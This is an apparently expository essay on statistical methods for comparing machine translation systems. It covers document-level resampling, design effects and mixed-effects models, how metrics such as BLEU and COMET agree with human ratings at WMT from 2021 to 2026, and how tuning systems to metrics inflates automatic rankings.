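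In *DOC2FRC*, Wang and colleagues compared the d-BLEU scores of each pair of systems by drawing 10,000 samples of documents and running a one-sided test at the 0.05 level. d-BLEU suits sampling by document because it already treats each document as one long segment.

One study tested several ways of training two base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Tower-7B, to translate documents in chunks. One method, SEP, trains separate models for different amounts of context, and another, STAIR, trains a single model on all of them. On TED talks, versions of both that used up to two preceding chunks as context beat the base models and those trained on whole documents, with p-values of at most 0.0001. SEP's lead over STAIR was significant in only one of four settings, when Qwen2.5-7B translated from English (p = 0.004). With two chunks of context, SEP scored 38.32 in that setting and STAIR scored 36.97. SEP's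 leads of 0.5 to 0.7 points in the other three settings were not significant.

Documents can still be the wrong unit to resample. The Chinese test set in *DOC2FRC* consists of chapters from six web novels, and chapters of the same novel share characters, style and vocabulary. Treating the novels as the units would leave six observations, the minimum for a significant result in a two-sided randomisation test. The paper's news test set, GlobVDoc, avoids one form of overlap by using each English article for only one target language. If the same article appeared in nine languages, the nine results would not be independent.

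The bootstrap also understates uncertainty when there are few documents. Resampling two documents gives only four equally likely draws. If A leads on both documents, it leads in all four draws, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Yet if the two systems were equally good, one or the other would win both documents half the time. GlobVDoc has ten documents per language pair. With that many, a one-sided bootstrap on the average of document scores at the 0.05 level would give a false alarm about 8% of the time, assuming the document differences are roughly normally distributed. A randomisation test on documents does not have this problem.

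Kim and colleagues compared coherent documents with mixtures of several systems' output, and used both kinds of resampling. To check whether annotators ranked the systems alike in the two conditions, they resampled their 23 source documents 10,000 times, because resampling segments "would understate the variance". Agreement between the rankings fell below the minimum they had set in 22.5% of the samples, and they note that the result depended largely on which documents a sample contained.

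For separate domains, they resampled segments, since fiction had only two documents. These are the 95% intervals for the agreement between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Domain | Documents | Segments | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 13 | 80 | 0.556 to 0.867 | 0.311 |
| Social media | 8 | 90 | 0.378 to 0.778 | 0.400 |
| Fiction | 2 | 137 | 0.422 to 0.689 | 0.267 |

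Fiction has the narrowest interval although it has the fewest documents, so the interval looks far more precise than it is. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the fiction result with caution.

Their main finding, that annotators scored the coherent and mixed documents within three points of each other, is also less secure than it looks. The test used 308 pairs of ratings as observations. A design effect of about 3.7 would widen the interval enough to reach the three-point margin. If the pairs are spread over the documents in the same way as the segments, an r of about 0.08 would produce a design effect that large.

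### The cost in statistical power

The main argument against resampling documents is that it makes real differences harder to detect, and many test sets are already too small. In the invented example with 20 documents, a true lead of 0.004 would be significant in about 52% of test sets if the segments were independent, but in only about 22% with an r of 0.1. Reaching 80% power with that r would take about 114 documents of 20 segments each.

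Most of this loss comes from the data. A segment-level test would produce more significant results, but it would also produce them for equal systems a quarter of the time. Document resampling itself reduces power when r is close to zero, because the researcher then estimates the variance from 20 numbers instead of 400. This reduction is small with 20 documents, from 52% to just under 48%, but severe with three or four.

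### More documents, two-stage resampling and mixed-effects models

The best remedy is to spread the same amount of text over more documents. Here are the 400 segments again, with r still at 0.1:

| Documents | Segments per document | Design effect | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4.9 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 1.17 | 0.24 |
| 80 | 5 | 1.4 | 1.69 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.046 |

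Making the documents longer helps very little. If r stays at 0.1, 20 documents never provide more information than 200 independent segments (20/0.1), however long they are.

Cutting a chapter into pieces does not produce more independent documents. In the two WMT25 language pairs with MQM ratings, the organisers divided the fiction into chunks of at most 12 sentences, and annotators rated each chunk as a separate document. This spared the annotators long sessions, but the chunks still came from the same stories.

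WMT's 2026 test set has many more documents than the 2025 set. *North Small Translate* reports 171 documents and 998 mostly paragraph-length segments per language pair. *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building substitute references, counts 198 documents for each of the 14 pairs with English source texts. The counts may differ because the papers include different domains. With a within-document correlation r of 0.1, the 998 segments would be equivalent to up to about 670 independent ones, five times the equivalent number for the four common domains of WMT25.

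However, researchers can't use short documents to test whether a system keeps names and tone consistent over a whole chapter. They need whole chapters, and therefore many different books.

Two-stage resampling draws documents and then draws segments within each chosen document. The second draw adds variation that the choice of documents already reflects, so the test is less likely to find a significant difference. In the example with 20 documents, the standard error would be roughly a tenth too large. With very few documents, this extra variation can partly offset the bootstrap's tendency to understate the standard error, but two-stage resampling cannot show how the systems would do on a new document.

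A mixed-effects model estimates the document effect directly. For segment i of document c, the difference between the two systems is:

d(i, c) = δ + u(c) + e(i, c)

δ is A's average lead, u(c) is how much document c favours A or B relative to that average, and e(i, c) is the remaining variation. If u has variance τ² and e has variance σ², then r = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The model uses all the segments and can handle documents of different lengths.

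*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents a similar model for raw scores, with one effect per group of questions that applies equally to every language model. For translation, the model also needs an effect for each combination of document and system. Without it, the model would treat the differences between the systems' scores as independent, because an effect that raises both scores equally disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

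The model also assumes that all documents have the same τ² and σ², but segments in a legal text that repeats the same terms may be much more strongly correlated than segments in a loose social media thread. The paper suggests comparing the model's result with clustered standard errors, which do not need this assumption. Both methods need enough documents to estimate how much documents differ, which is only roughly possible with fourteen news articles and almost impossible with two chapters of one story.

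## Which metric agrees with human ratings

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same translations. Large studies from 2021 and 2024 found that COMET agrees with human ratings more often than BLEU does, but at WMT 2025 BLEU agreed more often. Which metric agrees more depends on the texts, languages and systems in the test, and a little on how researchers measure agreement.

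### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the correlation between the systems' average human ratings and their average metric scores. One very bad system can push this correlation close to 1. Suppose annotators give five systems 80, 81, 82, 83 and 30, and a metric gives them 83, 82, 81, 80 and 30. The correlation is 0.995, although the metric ranks the four good systems in reverse order.

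Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of system pairs for which the metric and the annotators prefer the same system. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, trace the measure to Kocmi and colleagues' 2021 study *To Ship or Not to Ship*. The five systems in the example form ten pairs. The metric is right about the four pairs that include the bad system and wrong about the other six, so its accuracy is 40%, worse than guessing. Without ties, Kendall's τ equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 75% is a τ of 0.5.

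Pairwise accuracy gives every pair the same weight. A metric loses as much for reversing two systems that people can hardly tell apart as for reversing a good system and a terrible one. Brian Thompson and colleagues proposed soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) in 2024 to fix this, and WMT adopted it the same year. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of systems, run a one-sided significance test on the human ratings. A p-value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, one near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the ratings favour neither.
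2. Run the same test on the metric's scores.
3. Give the metric a credit of 1 − |p(people) − p(metric)|.
4. Average the credits over all pairs.

Three invented pairs show the difference:

| Pair | p-value, people | p-value, metric | Same order? | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes | 0.99 |
| C and D | 0.45 | 0.55 | no | 0.90 |
| E and F | 0.03 | 0.40 | yes | 0.63 |

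Pairwise accuracy is 67% and SPA is 0.84. The metric ranks C and D in the wrong order, but this lowers SPA only a little because neither the human ratings nor the metric scores show a clear difference between them. E and F lower it more. The metric ranks them correctly, but its scores don't show the clear difference found in the human ratings.

WMT calculates these p-values by resampling segments, so in a test set with a few long documents, the p-values for both the human ratings and the metric scores will be too low.

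WMT also checks agreement segment by segment. It compares only translations of the same source segment, because a metric could otherwise appear to agree with annotators just by tracking how hard each source text is to translate. For each pair of translations, the metric agrees with the annotator if it gives a higher score to the one the annotator rated higher, or if it ties them when the annotator gave them the same score. Learned metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so the procedure treats very small differences as ties.

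### COMET's lead from 2021 to 2024

In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, COMET's pairwise accuracy was almost nine percentage points higher than BLEU's. COMET also did better in WMT's 2024 comparison of metrics, where COMET-22 averaged 0.688 across system-level and segment-level tests, compared with 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

In *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues studied how far apart two systems' scores have to be before people notice a difference. They compared the size of each metric gap with annotators' preferences across 6,530 pairs of systems. They found that judging by the gap is more stable than judging by a p-value, which depends on the size of the test set.

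A COMET-22 gap of 0.0056 on the 0-to-1 scale was enough for the metric and the annotators to agree on the better system 80% of the time. BLEU and chrF gaps were unreliable when the two systems were unrelated, such as products of different companies, because differences in wording alone can cause a gap.

A rule based on gaps does not replace a significance test, because a large gap on 50 segments may be luck. A researcher needs the test to rule out luck, and the size of the gap to judge whether the difference matters.

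### Score gaps that people notice

WMT's organisers ask how large a metric gap has to be before human ratings also show a statistically significant difference. In 2024, an 80% chance of such a difference required a gap of 5.4 BLEU points for English to German and 11 for English to Spanish. Many translation papers have claimed progress based on gains of one or two points.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, by Lavie and colleagues, repeats the analysis for 14 language pairs combined. The organisers ran a t-test on the human ratings of every pair of systems. They then fitted a curve that can only rise or stay level, showing how the chance of a significant human difference grows with the metric gap. A second curve shows the chance that the gap is significant under the metric itself. These are the gaps at which each chance reaches 80%:

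| Metric | Significant under the metric | Significant in human ratings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| CometKiwi | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A lead of one BLEU point is therefore usually statistically significant, but it is only a third of the gap that human raters usually confirm. For COMET-22, a lead of 0.4 points on the 100-point scale is usually significant, but raters usually confirm a lead of 1.7. The invented COMET lead of 0.004 from the earlier examples equals 0.4 on that scale, so it would need to be about four times as large to reach that level. In the *DOC2FRC* comparison of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on web novels, the widest gaps were 1.3 BLEU points and 0.5 COMET points. Those are document-level scores, so the thresholds apply only roughly,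 but both gaps are far too small to expect readers to prefer one system.

The BLEU threshold of 3.0 is lower than the 2024 figures partly because the 2025 analysis used different criteria. It also considers which system scores higher on the metric and in the human ratings, and it doesn't count a disagreement against the metric when the human preference is statistically insignificant. Pooling 14 language pairs hides differences between their thresholds, which the 2024 results suggest vary by a factor of two or more. The t-test on the human ratings wrongly treats segments as independent, so a stricter test would probably raise all the thresholds. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the figures in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

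### BLEU ahead of COMET at WMT 2025

The same study compared 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings, mostly ESA. Twelve were general-purpose language models, which the organisers gave a short scoring instruction and no examples. This is how some of the 48 did on the 14 language pairs with references:

| Evaluator | Systems (SPA) | Segments (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
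| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | 0.509 | 0.193 |

TASER-Ref uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the reference translation. YiSi-1 resembles BERTScore but gives rarer words more weight, and it is not trained on human ratings.

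Language models were best at ranking whole systems. YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore were best at ranking translations of a single segment, ahead of every metric trained on human ratings. BLEU beat COMET-22 at both levels, though by only 0.004 on segments. The better metrics' segment scores were so close that their order matters less than the loss of COMET-22's usual advantage.

The two Sentinel metrics are controls. Sentinel-src scores a translation from the source text alone, so it gives every system the same score. Its SPA of 0.509 shows roughly what a useless metric gets. On segments it can only predict ties, so its accuracy of 0.193 suggests that annotators gave both translations the same score in about a fifth of the comparisons. Sentinel-cand uses only the translation. It still ranked systems better than CometKiwi, which scores the translation against the source and which many researchers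 use when they have no reference.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 ranked systems well but segments badly, likely because of random errors. Scores that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low largely average out over a few hundred segments, but they make comparisons of single segments unreliable. An overlap metric's errors are less random, because a system that rephrases freely loses points in segment after segment. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are now old, and newer models may do better on segments.

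The pairwise accuracies suggest that COMET's fall explains more of the reversal than any improvement in BLEU:

| Study | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| WMT 2025 | 76.7% | 70.1% |

The studies used different COMET models, languages and human rating protocols, so the comparison is rough. But BLEU's figure hardly changed, while COMET's dropped by 13 points.

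### Possible reasons for the reversal

The choice of measure made almost no difference. SPA averages BLEU's segment scores, but researchers don't normally compute BLEU that way, so Lavie and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary pairwise accuracy, which doesn't require that averaging. BLEU got 0.770 with SPA and 0.767 with pairwise accuracy, and COMET-22 got 0.709 and 0.701.

Some systems in the test had used automatic metrics in training, which inflates their scores on those metrics. When the organisers kept only systems that had probably not done so, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services, COMET-22's SPA rose to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.769. Training on metrics can therefore account for BLEU's lead in ranking systems, but not for why COMET-22 only drew level after being well ahead in earlier years.

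Reference quality affected BLEU more than COMET-22. In five language pairs, annotators put the human reference alone in the top group, and in three others (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German) they ranked it in the middle. BLEU's system-level agreement with human ratings was 0.151 lower in those three pairs than in the other five, while COMET-22's was 0.043 lower. BLEU's drop was 0.108 larger, which exceeds its average lead of 0.061 over COMET-22, so BLEU may well have trailed COMET-22 in those three pairs.

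The two groups also contain different languages, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The small language models that the organisers used as judges did better in the second group, by up to 0.201, even though they did not use the references. They probably handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic.

The organisers also point to the choice of texts. The sources were difficult, the segments were paragraphs, and each language pair had fewer segments than in past years. Longer segments could plausibly hurt COMET-22 in particular. It averages the vectors of all the words in a segment, so a serious mistake counts for less in a paragraph of 100 words than in a sentence of ten. BLEU and chrF have more n-grams to count in a paragraph, which makes their segment scores less erratic. Nobody has yet shown how much of the reversal comes from length, because the languages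 and systems changed at the same time.

The organisers' choice of segments for human rating could also have affected the result. To save money, they had annotators rate only the half of the source segments that the systems had translated most differently, and they measured those differences with chrF, one of the metrics being tested. This gave chrF no direct advantage, because the organisers compared the systems' outputs with one another and not with the reference.

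The selection of segments could indirectly make overlap metrics look better or worse. It drops segments on which the outputs are nearly identical, including those where one word, such as "approved" instead of "rejected", reverses the meaning and overlap metrics do badly. But it keeps segments on which systems paraphrase freely, where overlap metrics also do badly. The organisers' follow-up analyses tested the measure, the tuned systems and the references, but not the selection. Rating a random sample of the discarded segments would show whether it mattered.

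### Translations that fail completely

Many language pairs in 2025 were new to learned metrics, and some systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. The organisers tested whether metrics catch translations that an annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. For each metric they picked the cut-off that gave the highest F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures the metric catches:

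| Evaluator | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Bhojpuri | English to Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second annotator | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| Claude 4 as judge | 77% | 61% | 73% |
| COMET-22 | 79% | 30% | 42% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Sentinel-src | 76% | 18% | 8% |

On Arabic, COMET-22 and BLEU did barely better than Sentinel-src (last row), which scored 76% without using the translation. A program would presumably get that score by flagging every translation, because more than half of the Arabic translations counted as failures.

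BLEU's 18% for Serbian is surprising, since output in Latin letters shares almost no words with a Cyrillic reference and should score near zero. A possible reason is that annotators disagreed about how serious the wrong script was. In the WMT researcher's recheck of the Serbian ratings, segments marked down only for their Latin script were rated from 10 to 90. If BLEU flagged the higher-rated ones, those would count as false alarms. Whether the right script is essential is a decision about the task that can't be made from BLEU scores.

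### The 2026 ratings

WMT repeated the comparison in 2026, with baselines that included BLEU, chrF, YiSi-1, BERTScore and COMET-22 as well as newer language models such as Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The subtitle of the findings on Machine Translate suggests that small open models have become competitive. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *CompactQE*, where open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters scored translations and listed the errors in a single step. At system level, these models agreed with human ratings better than traditional neural metrics did.

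The 2026 human ratings also allow a direct check on chrF. Many language pairs had no human reference, so the researchers behind *In the Blind* built substitutes, called pseudo-references. Seven models translated each document, quality estimation metrics scored the candidates, and a program kept one, which a language model corrected in a few cases. The researchers then ranked WMT's systems by chrF against the pseudo-references and compared the result with the human ranking:

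| Segments | Reference | Systems | Kendall's τ with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 language pairs | pseudo-reference | 38 | 0.63 |
| 1,363 segments with a human translation | pseudo-reference | 30 | 0.83 |
| The same 1,363 segments | human translation | 30 | 0.82 |

A τ of 0.82 means that chrF and the annotators put about 91% of system pairs in the same order. That is high for a metric that only counts character sequences, but the test was probably easier than the one in 2025. Annotators rated different systems on different segments, some of which were much easier to translate. A system with mostly easy segments will get high scores from both chrF and the annotators.

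The pseudo-references also favoured GPT-5.5, which wrote 23% of them. It had the highest chrF score of any system but came only eighth in the human ratings. WMT's official references for the 2026 metrics task have a similar weakness, because they are machine translations that people have edited or a program has selected. BLEU and chrF will tend to give higher scores to systems that resemble the one that produced the original draft.

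Learned metrics did badly in the same study. To decide which metric should choose the pseudo-references, the researchers first tested three of them on 25,824 translations that people had rated at WMT 2025:

| Metric | Kendall's τ over systems | Correct choice between two translations |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 0.29 | 58.3% |
| CometKiwi-XL | 0.17 | 56.6% |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.12 | 55.9% |

In the same study, xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while human annotators marked 0.72. The number of errors it marked was only weakly related to the human score.

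MetricX-24 did best, so it was used to select the pseudo-references for 2026. On average, it gave its best scores to TranslateGemma, a translation model from Google, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Annotators later gave the TranslateGemma translations that it selected an average of 54.1, against 79.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for Gemini. Across all seven model families, the rank correlation between MetricX-24's scores and the human ratings was 0.07, which is practically none.

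These averages exaggerate the failure, because each family's human ratings come only from documents where MetricX-24 picked it, which are the documents where the metric was most likely to overrate it. But the difficulty of the documents doesn't explain the result. On segments where MetricX-24 picked a candidate from an open model, annotators gave the pseudo-references 69.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's own submission 80.8. Where it picked one from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, the scores were 83.1 and 84.3. A metric that agreed best with people one year therefore led to poor choices the next, on new texts, new languages and better systems.

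Evidence from outside WMT also suggests that overlap metrics now agree with human ratings better than their reputation implies. Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, collected 984 ESA ratings of English-to-German translations of their own material. Overlap metrics agreed with these ratings substantially better than in earlier studies, while neural metrics agreed about as well as before. The sample covers only 53 documents, and the raters were language technology practitioners, not professional translators.

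Evidence on the quality of human translations is also mixed. *REBEAL* (2026) counts the errors that annotators marked in WMT references from 2022 to 2024, and argues in its subtitle that human references are no longer the best translations. But human translations made from scratch came first in the 2026 ratings.

Other positions in the 2026 ranking depend on how the human ratings are averaged. When *In the Blind* averaged them over segments, its pseudo-references came 13th of 44 systems. When it averaged within each document first, they fell to 20th, and machine translations edited by people rose from eighth to second. Speech transcripts cause most of this shift because each is a document with a single segment. They make up 20% of the pseudo-references' rated segments but 66% of the documents. A metric can agree with one of these rankings and disagree with the other, so a study that reports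 agreement with human ratings also has to report how it averaged them.

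## From a higher score to a claim of capability

Machine translation papers often go from "our system scores higher" to "our system translates better" in one sentence. The claim about quality follows from the score only if five premises hold:

1. System A scores higher than system B under equal conditions.
2. The gap is not an accident of which texts the test set contains.
3. The metric tracks quality for these systems, languages and text lengths.
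4. Nobody tuned either system to the metric.
5. The test texts represent the ability named in the claim.

A researcher who has both systems' outputs can recompute the scores and run a paired test, which accounts for sampling noise if it resamples whole documents. The other premises of a capability claim need evidence beyond the scores, such as human ratings and information about how the developers built each system. Without that evidence, the researcher can still claim that A scores higher than B on a named metric and test set.

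### Equal conditions

A score depends on how researchers run a model as well as on the model. The WMT25 organisers gave every language model the same short instruction. Kocmi and colleagues note that this may have disadvantaged TowerPlus and EuroLLM, whose developers had trained them with specific translation instructions. The organisers also turned off reasoning, the working-out that some models produce before they answer, for Qwen3-235B, to prevent errors in data collection. They left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced 16.4 million tokens of output and cost $251 to run, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in the human ratings, but it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed.

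Scores copied from other papers are even harder to compare. In 2021, Benjamin Marie and two colleagues published a survey of 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. They found that authors increasingly relied on BLEU differences alone, without a significance test or human evaluation. Authors also tended to copy competitors' scores from earlier papers without confirming that the data and scoring matched. By then, researchers had proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU.

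Some of these habits seem to have lasted. In later counts by Cavalin and by Zouhar and their colleagues, nearly every translation paper still reported BLEU, and some did not name their COMET model.

### Choosing between good translations

COMET's agreement with human ratings varies between test sets, and at WMT 2025 it fell below BLEU's. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, tested whether automatic evaluators can rank competing translations of a single paragraph. They took about 200 paragraphs from WMT25 for each of two language pairs and drew eight systems' translations of each paragraph at random. They then compared the evaluators' rankings with the human ratings:

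| Evaluator | Kendall's τ, English to Chinese | Kendall's τ, English to Russian | Picked the best translation, Chinese | Picked the best translation, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge | 0.224 | 0.306 | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 0.023 | 0.064 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 15.2% | 11.0% |

The neural metrics did little better than a random choice among eight translations, which would be right 12.5% of the time. The best of them, a larger CometKiwi model, reached a τ of 0.052 for Chinese and 0.086 for Russian.

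Noisy human ratings partly explain the neural metrics' low τ. When several WMT25 annotators rated the same texts, their scores correlated at only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.36 for English to Russian, so even an excellent evaluator would get a low τ. However, Gemini 3.5 Flash did clearly better on the same ratings, so the ratings contain information about quality that the neural metrics missed.

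For speech, the source text that a metric receives is an automatic transcript, which may contain mistakes. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that a system working from the original video can lose points for translating what the speaker actually said when that differs from the transcript.

### Tuning to the metric

Metric-guided selection raises the score of the chosen candidate more than its quality. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a candidate's score is the sum of its quality and the metric's error:

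score = quality + error

In an invented example, a system produces eight candidates for each segment. Their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point and the metric's error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Both follow a normal distribution, and they are independent. The candidate with the highest score is then on average 3.2 points above a random candidate on the metric, but only 0.6 points above it in quality. With 100 candidates, the gains are 5.6 and 1.1 points. In general, the two gains are related by:

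quality gain = metric gain × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Here σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. In the example, the fraction is 1/5, so the metric overstates the improvement fivefold no matter how many candidates the system produces.

Using a metric as a reward in training has a similar effect, because the model learns to produce whatever the metric scores highly, including translations whose scores are too high. Both practices are legitimate and can improve translations, but the same metric, or a closely related one, cannot then show how large the improvement is.

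Both practices are common. Of the 36 teams that took part in WMT25, 11 reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding, and 9 mentioned selecting or filtering by quality estimation.

#### WMT24 and WMT25

The WMT organisers' automatic ranking has twice put a tuned system first. In 2024, they combined CometKiwi and MetricX into one ranking, and Unbabel-Tower70B came first in all 11 language pairs. Human annotators put it among the winners in eight pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine. According to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), the likely reason is that Unbabel used minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET.

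The 2025 ranking combined five metrics to reduce this risk. Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in every pair except English to Bhojpuri. These examples from both years leave out the human translations:

| Year and direction | First in the automatic ranking | Its human rating | System with the highest human rating | Its human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, English to Ukrainian | Unbabel-Tower70B | 89.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.5 |
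| 2024, English to Spanish | Unbabel-Tower70B | 88.9 | Dubformer | 93.4 |
| 2025, English to Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 88.2 | Algharb | 88.4 |
| 2025, English to Icelandic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 63.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 |
| 2025, English to Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 |

The automatic ranking was close to the human one for Chinese but useless for Egyptian Arabic. The Arabic score is probably so low because the system wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian variety the task required.

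Shy-hunyuan-MT is nevertheless a strong system for its size. It has 7 billion parameters, and human annotators rated it the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs. For English to Chinese, they rated it above Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.2 to 83.8.

Its developers had used two evaluators as training rewards, a large version of xCOMET and a prompt that has the language model DeepSeek V3 rate translations. The five metrics in the 2025 ranking included a smaller xCOMET and two language-model judges with a similar prompt, so three of the five were close relatives of the rewards. The separate scores show which of them favoured the system. (The organisers reversed the sign of MetricX, so higher is better in every column.)

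| Direction | System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 89.4 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| English to Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 91.5 | 83.8 | 88.7 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
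| English to Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |

In both directions, the three learned metrics gave Shy-hunyuan-MT the higher score, but the two language-model judges ranked the systems in the same order as the annotators. This suggests that training on xCOMET also raised the scores on CometKiwi and MetricX, which were trained on similar human ratings. Averaging the five metrics could not correct an error that three of them shared. The judges, however, greatly understated the gap for Arabic.

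The Bhojpuri exception fits this explanation, because the organisers ranked that pair by chrF++ alone. Shy-hunyuan-MT had no advantage there, and annotators gave it 1.7 out of 100. But it also came first on chrF++ for English to Maasai, so tuning to learned metrics cannot explain all of its wins on automatic metrics.

#### WMT26

Machine Translate's programme lists the findings of the 2026 task with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". *In the Blind* counts 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors for 48 systems in the published data.

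We can check an earlier automatic ranking against these ratings. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the systems with a metric that looks for errors in several passes. Wayfinder, Lumen and GPT-5.5 came near the top. Machine translations that people had edited had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations made from scratch were in the middle of the table, at 13.3.

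The human ratings put the human translations made from scratch above the edited ones, while FACET ranked the edited ones higher. The two rankings combine language pairs differently, so their exact positions are not comparable. Edited translations keep much of the machine's wording, which may be why FACET scored them highly.

Leaving out one of FACET's passes changed 10.1% of the scores, but no two systems swapped places. A ranking can therefore stay the same when the metric changes and still differ from the human ranking.

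#### Language-model judges as rewards

Language-model judges agreed with people better than learned metrics did in these examples, and developers have begun to tune systems to them. For their WMT26 entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate a text eight times, with each version meant to improve on the previous one. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the candidates in pairs, and the program kept the one with the best win-loss record. The program showed each pair in both orders because the judge's choice sometimes depended on which came first.

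This method chose better translations than neural metrics in the WMT25 test. However, a judge similar to the one that chose them would probably overrate them, for the same reason that COMET overrates a system that uses COMET to select its output. Gemini 3.5 Flash also judged its own translations against GPT-5.4's, which could have biased its choices toward its own style.

### Test texts and the ability in the claim

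A claim that a system translates better into Estonian covers many kinds of text, and results can vary widely between them. In the WMT25 human ratings for English to Estonian, the top score was 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on speech. Kocmi and colleagues caution that annotators who look for errors may give a high score to a fiction translation that has no errors but misses the author's voice.

Easy texts can also make a lead meaningless. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere's researchers had people rate one system's translations of the WMT24 and WMT26 test sets. This is the share of segments with at least one major error:

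| Target language | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Portuguese | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Average over nine languages | 15.8% | 24.0% |

In Portuguese on WMT24, more than nine out of ten segments have no major error. When major errors are this rare, most of the difference between two good systems' scores may come from word choices that the metric happens to score higher. The researchers make this point about xCOMET in particular. The two rounds of rating used partly different annotators and slightly different instructions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

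### A long-document claim from 2026

The same paper makes a claim about long texts that depends on every one of the five premises. Cohere's researchers report that their model had the second-best translation quality, behind DeepL, on the 9,900-word story that each system translated in a single request. Their evidence is an average xCOMET score over segments of the output. The paper's two other general scores give a different picture of some systems:

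| System | Long story, xCOMET | WMT24++ test set, xCOMET | WMT26 test set, GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL NextGen | 56.5 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| North Small Translate | 48.9 | 80.6 | 83.6 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 32.5 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| Command A+ | 30.5 | 81.0 | 76.5 |
| Google Translate | 21.3 | 80.8 | 68.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20.0 | 78.3 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19.4 | 79.2 | 79.5 |
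| Command A Translate | 0.0 | 76.9 | 70.0 |

Eight of the 16 entries scored between 19.3 and 21.5 on the long story, although their scores from the GPT-5.6 Sol judge on WMT26 ranged from 67.1 to 81.6. Such different systems are unlikely to have translated a story equally badly. More likely, their output was incomplete or had lost the segment boundaries, so that xCOMET compared passages that did not match. The paper does not describe how such output was scored. The zero for Command A Translate looks like a failed request, since xCOMET normally gives even poor translations some points.

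If this is right, the test mainly measures whether a system can return a long text complete and in the expected format. North Small Translate's lead over most competitors may be evidence of that ability, which is useful but different from translating better. DeepL's win is also hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, its service may split long texts before translating them.

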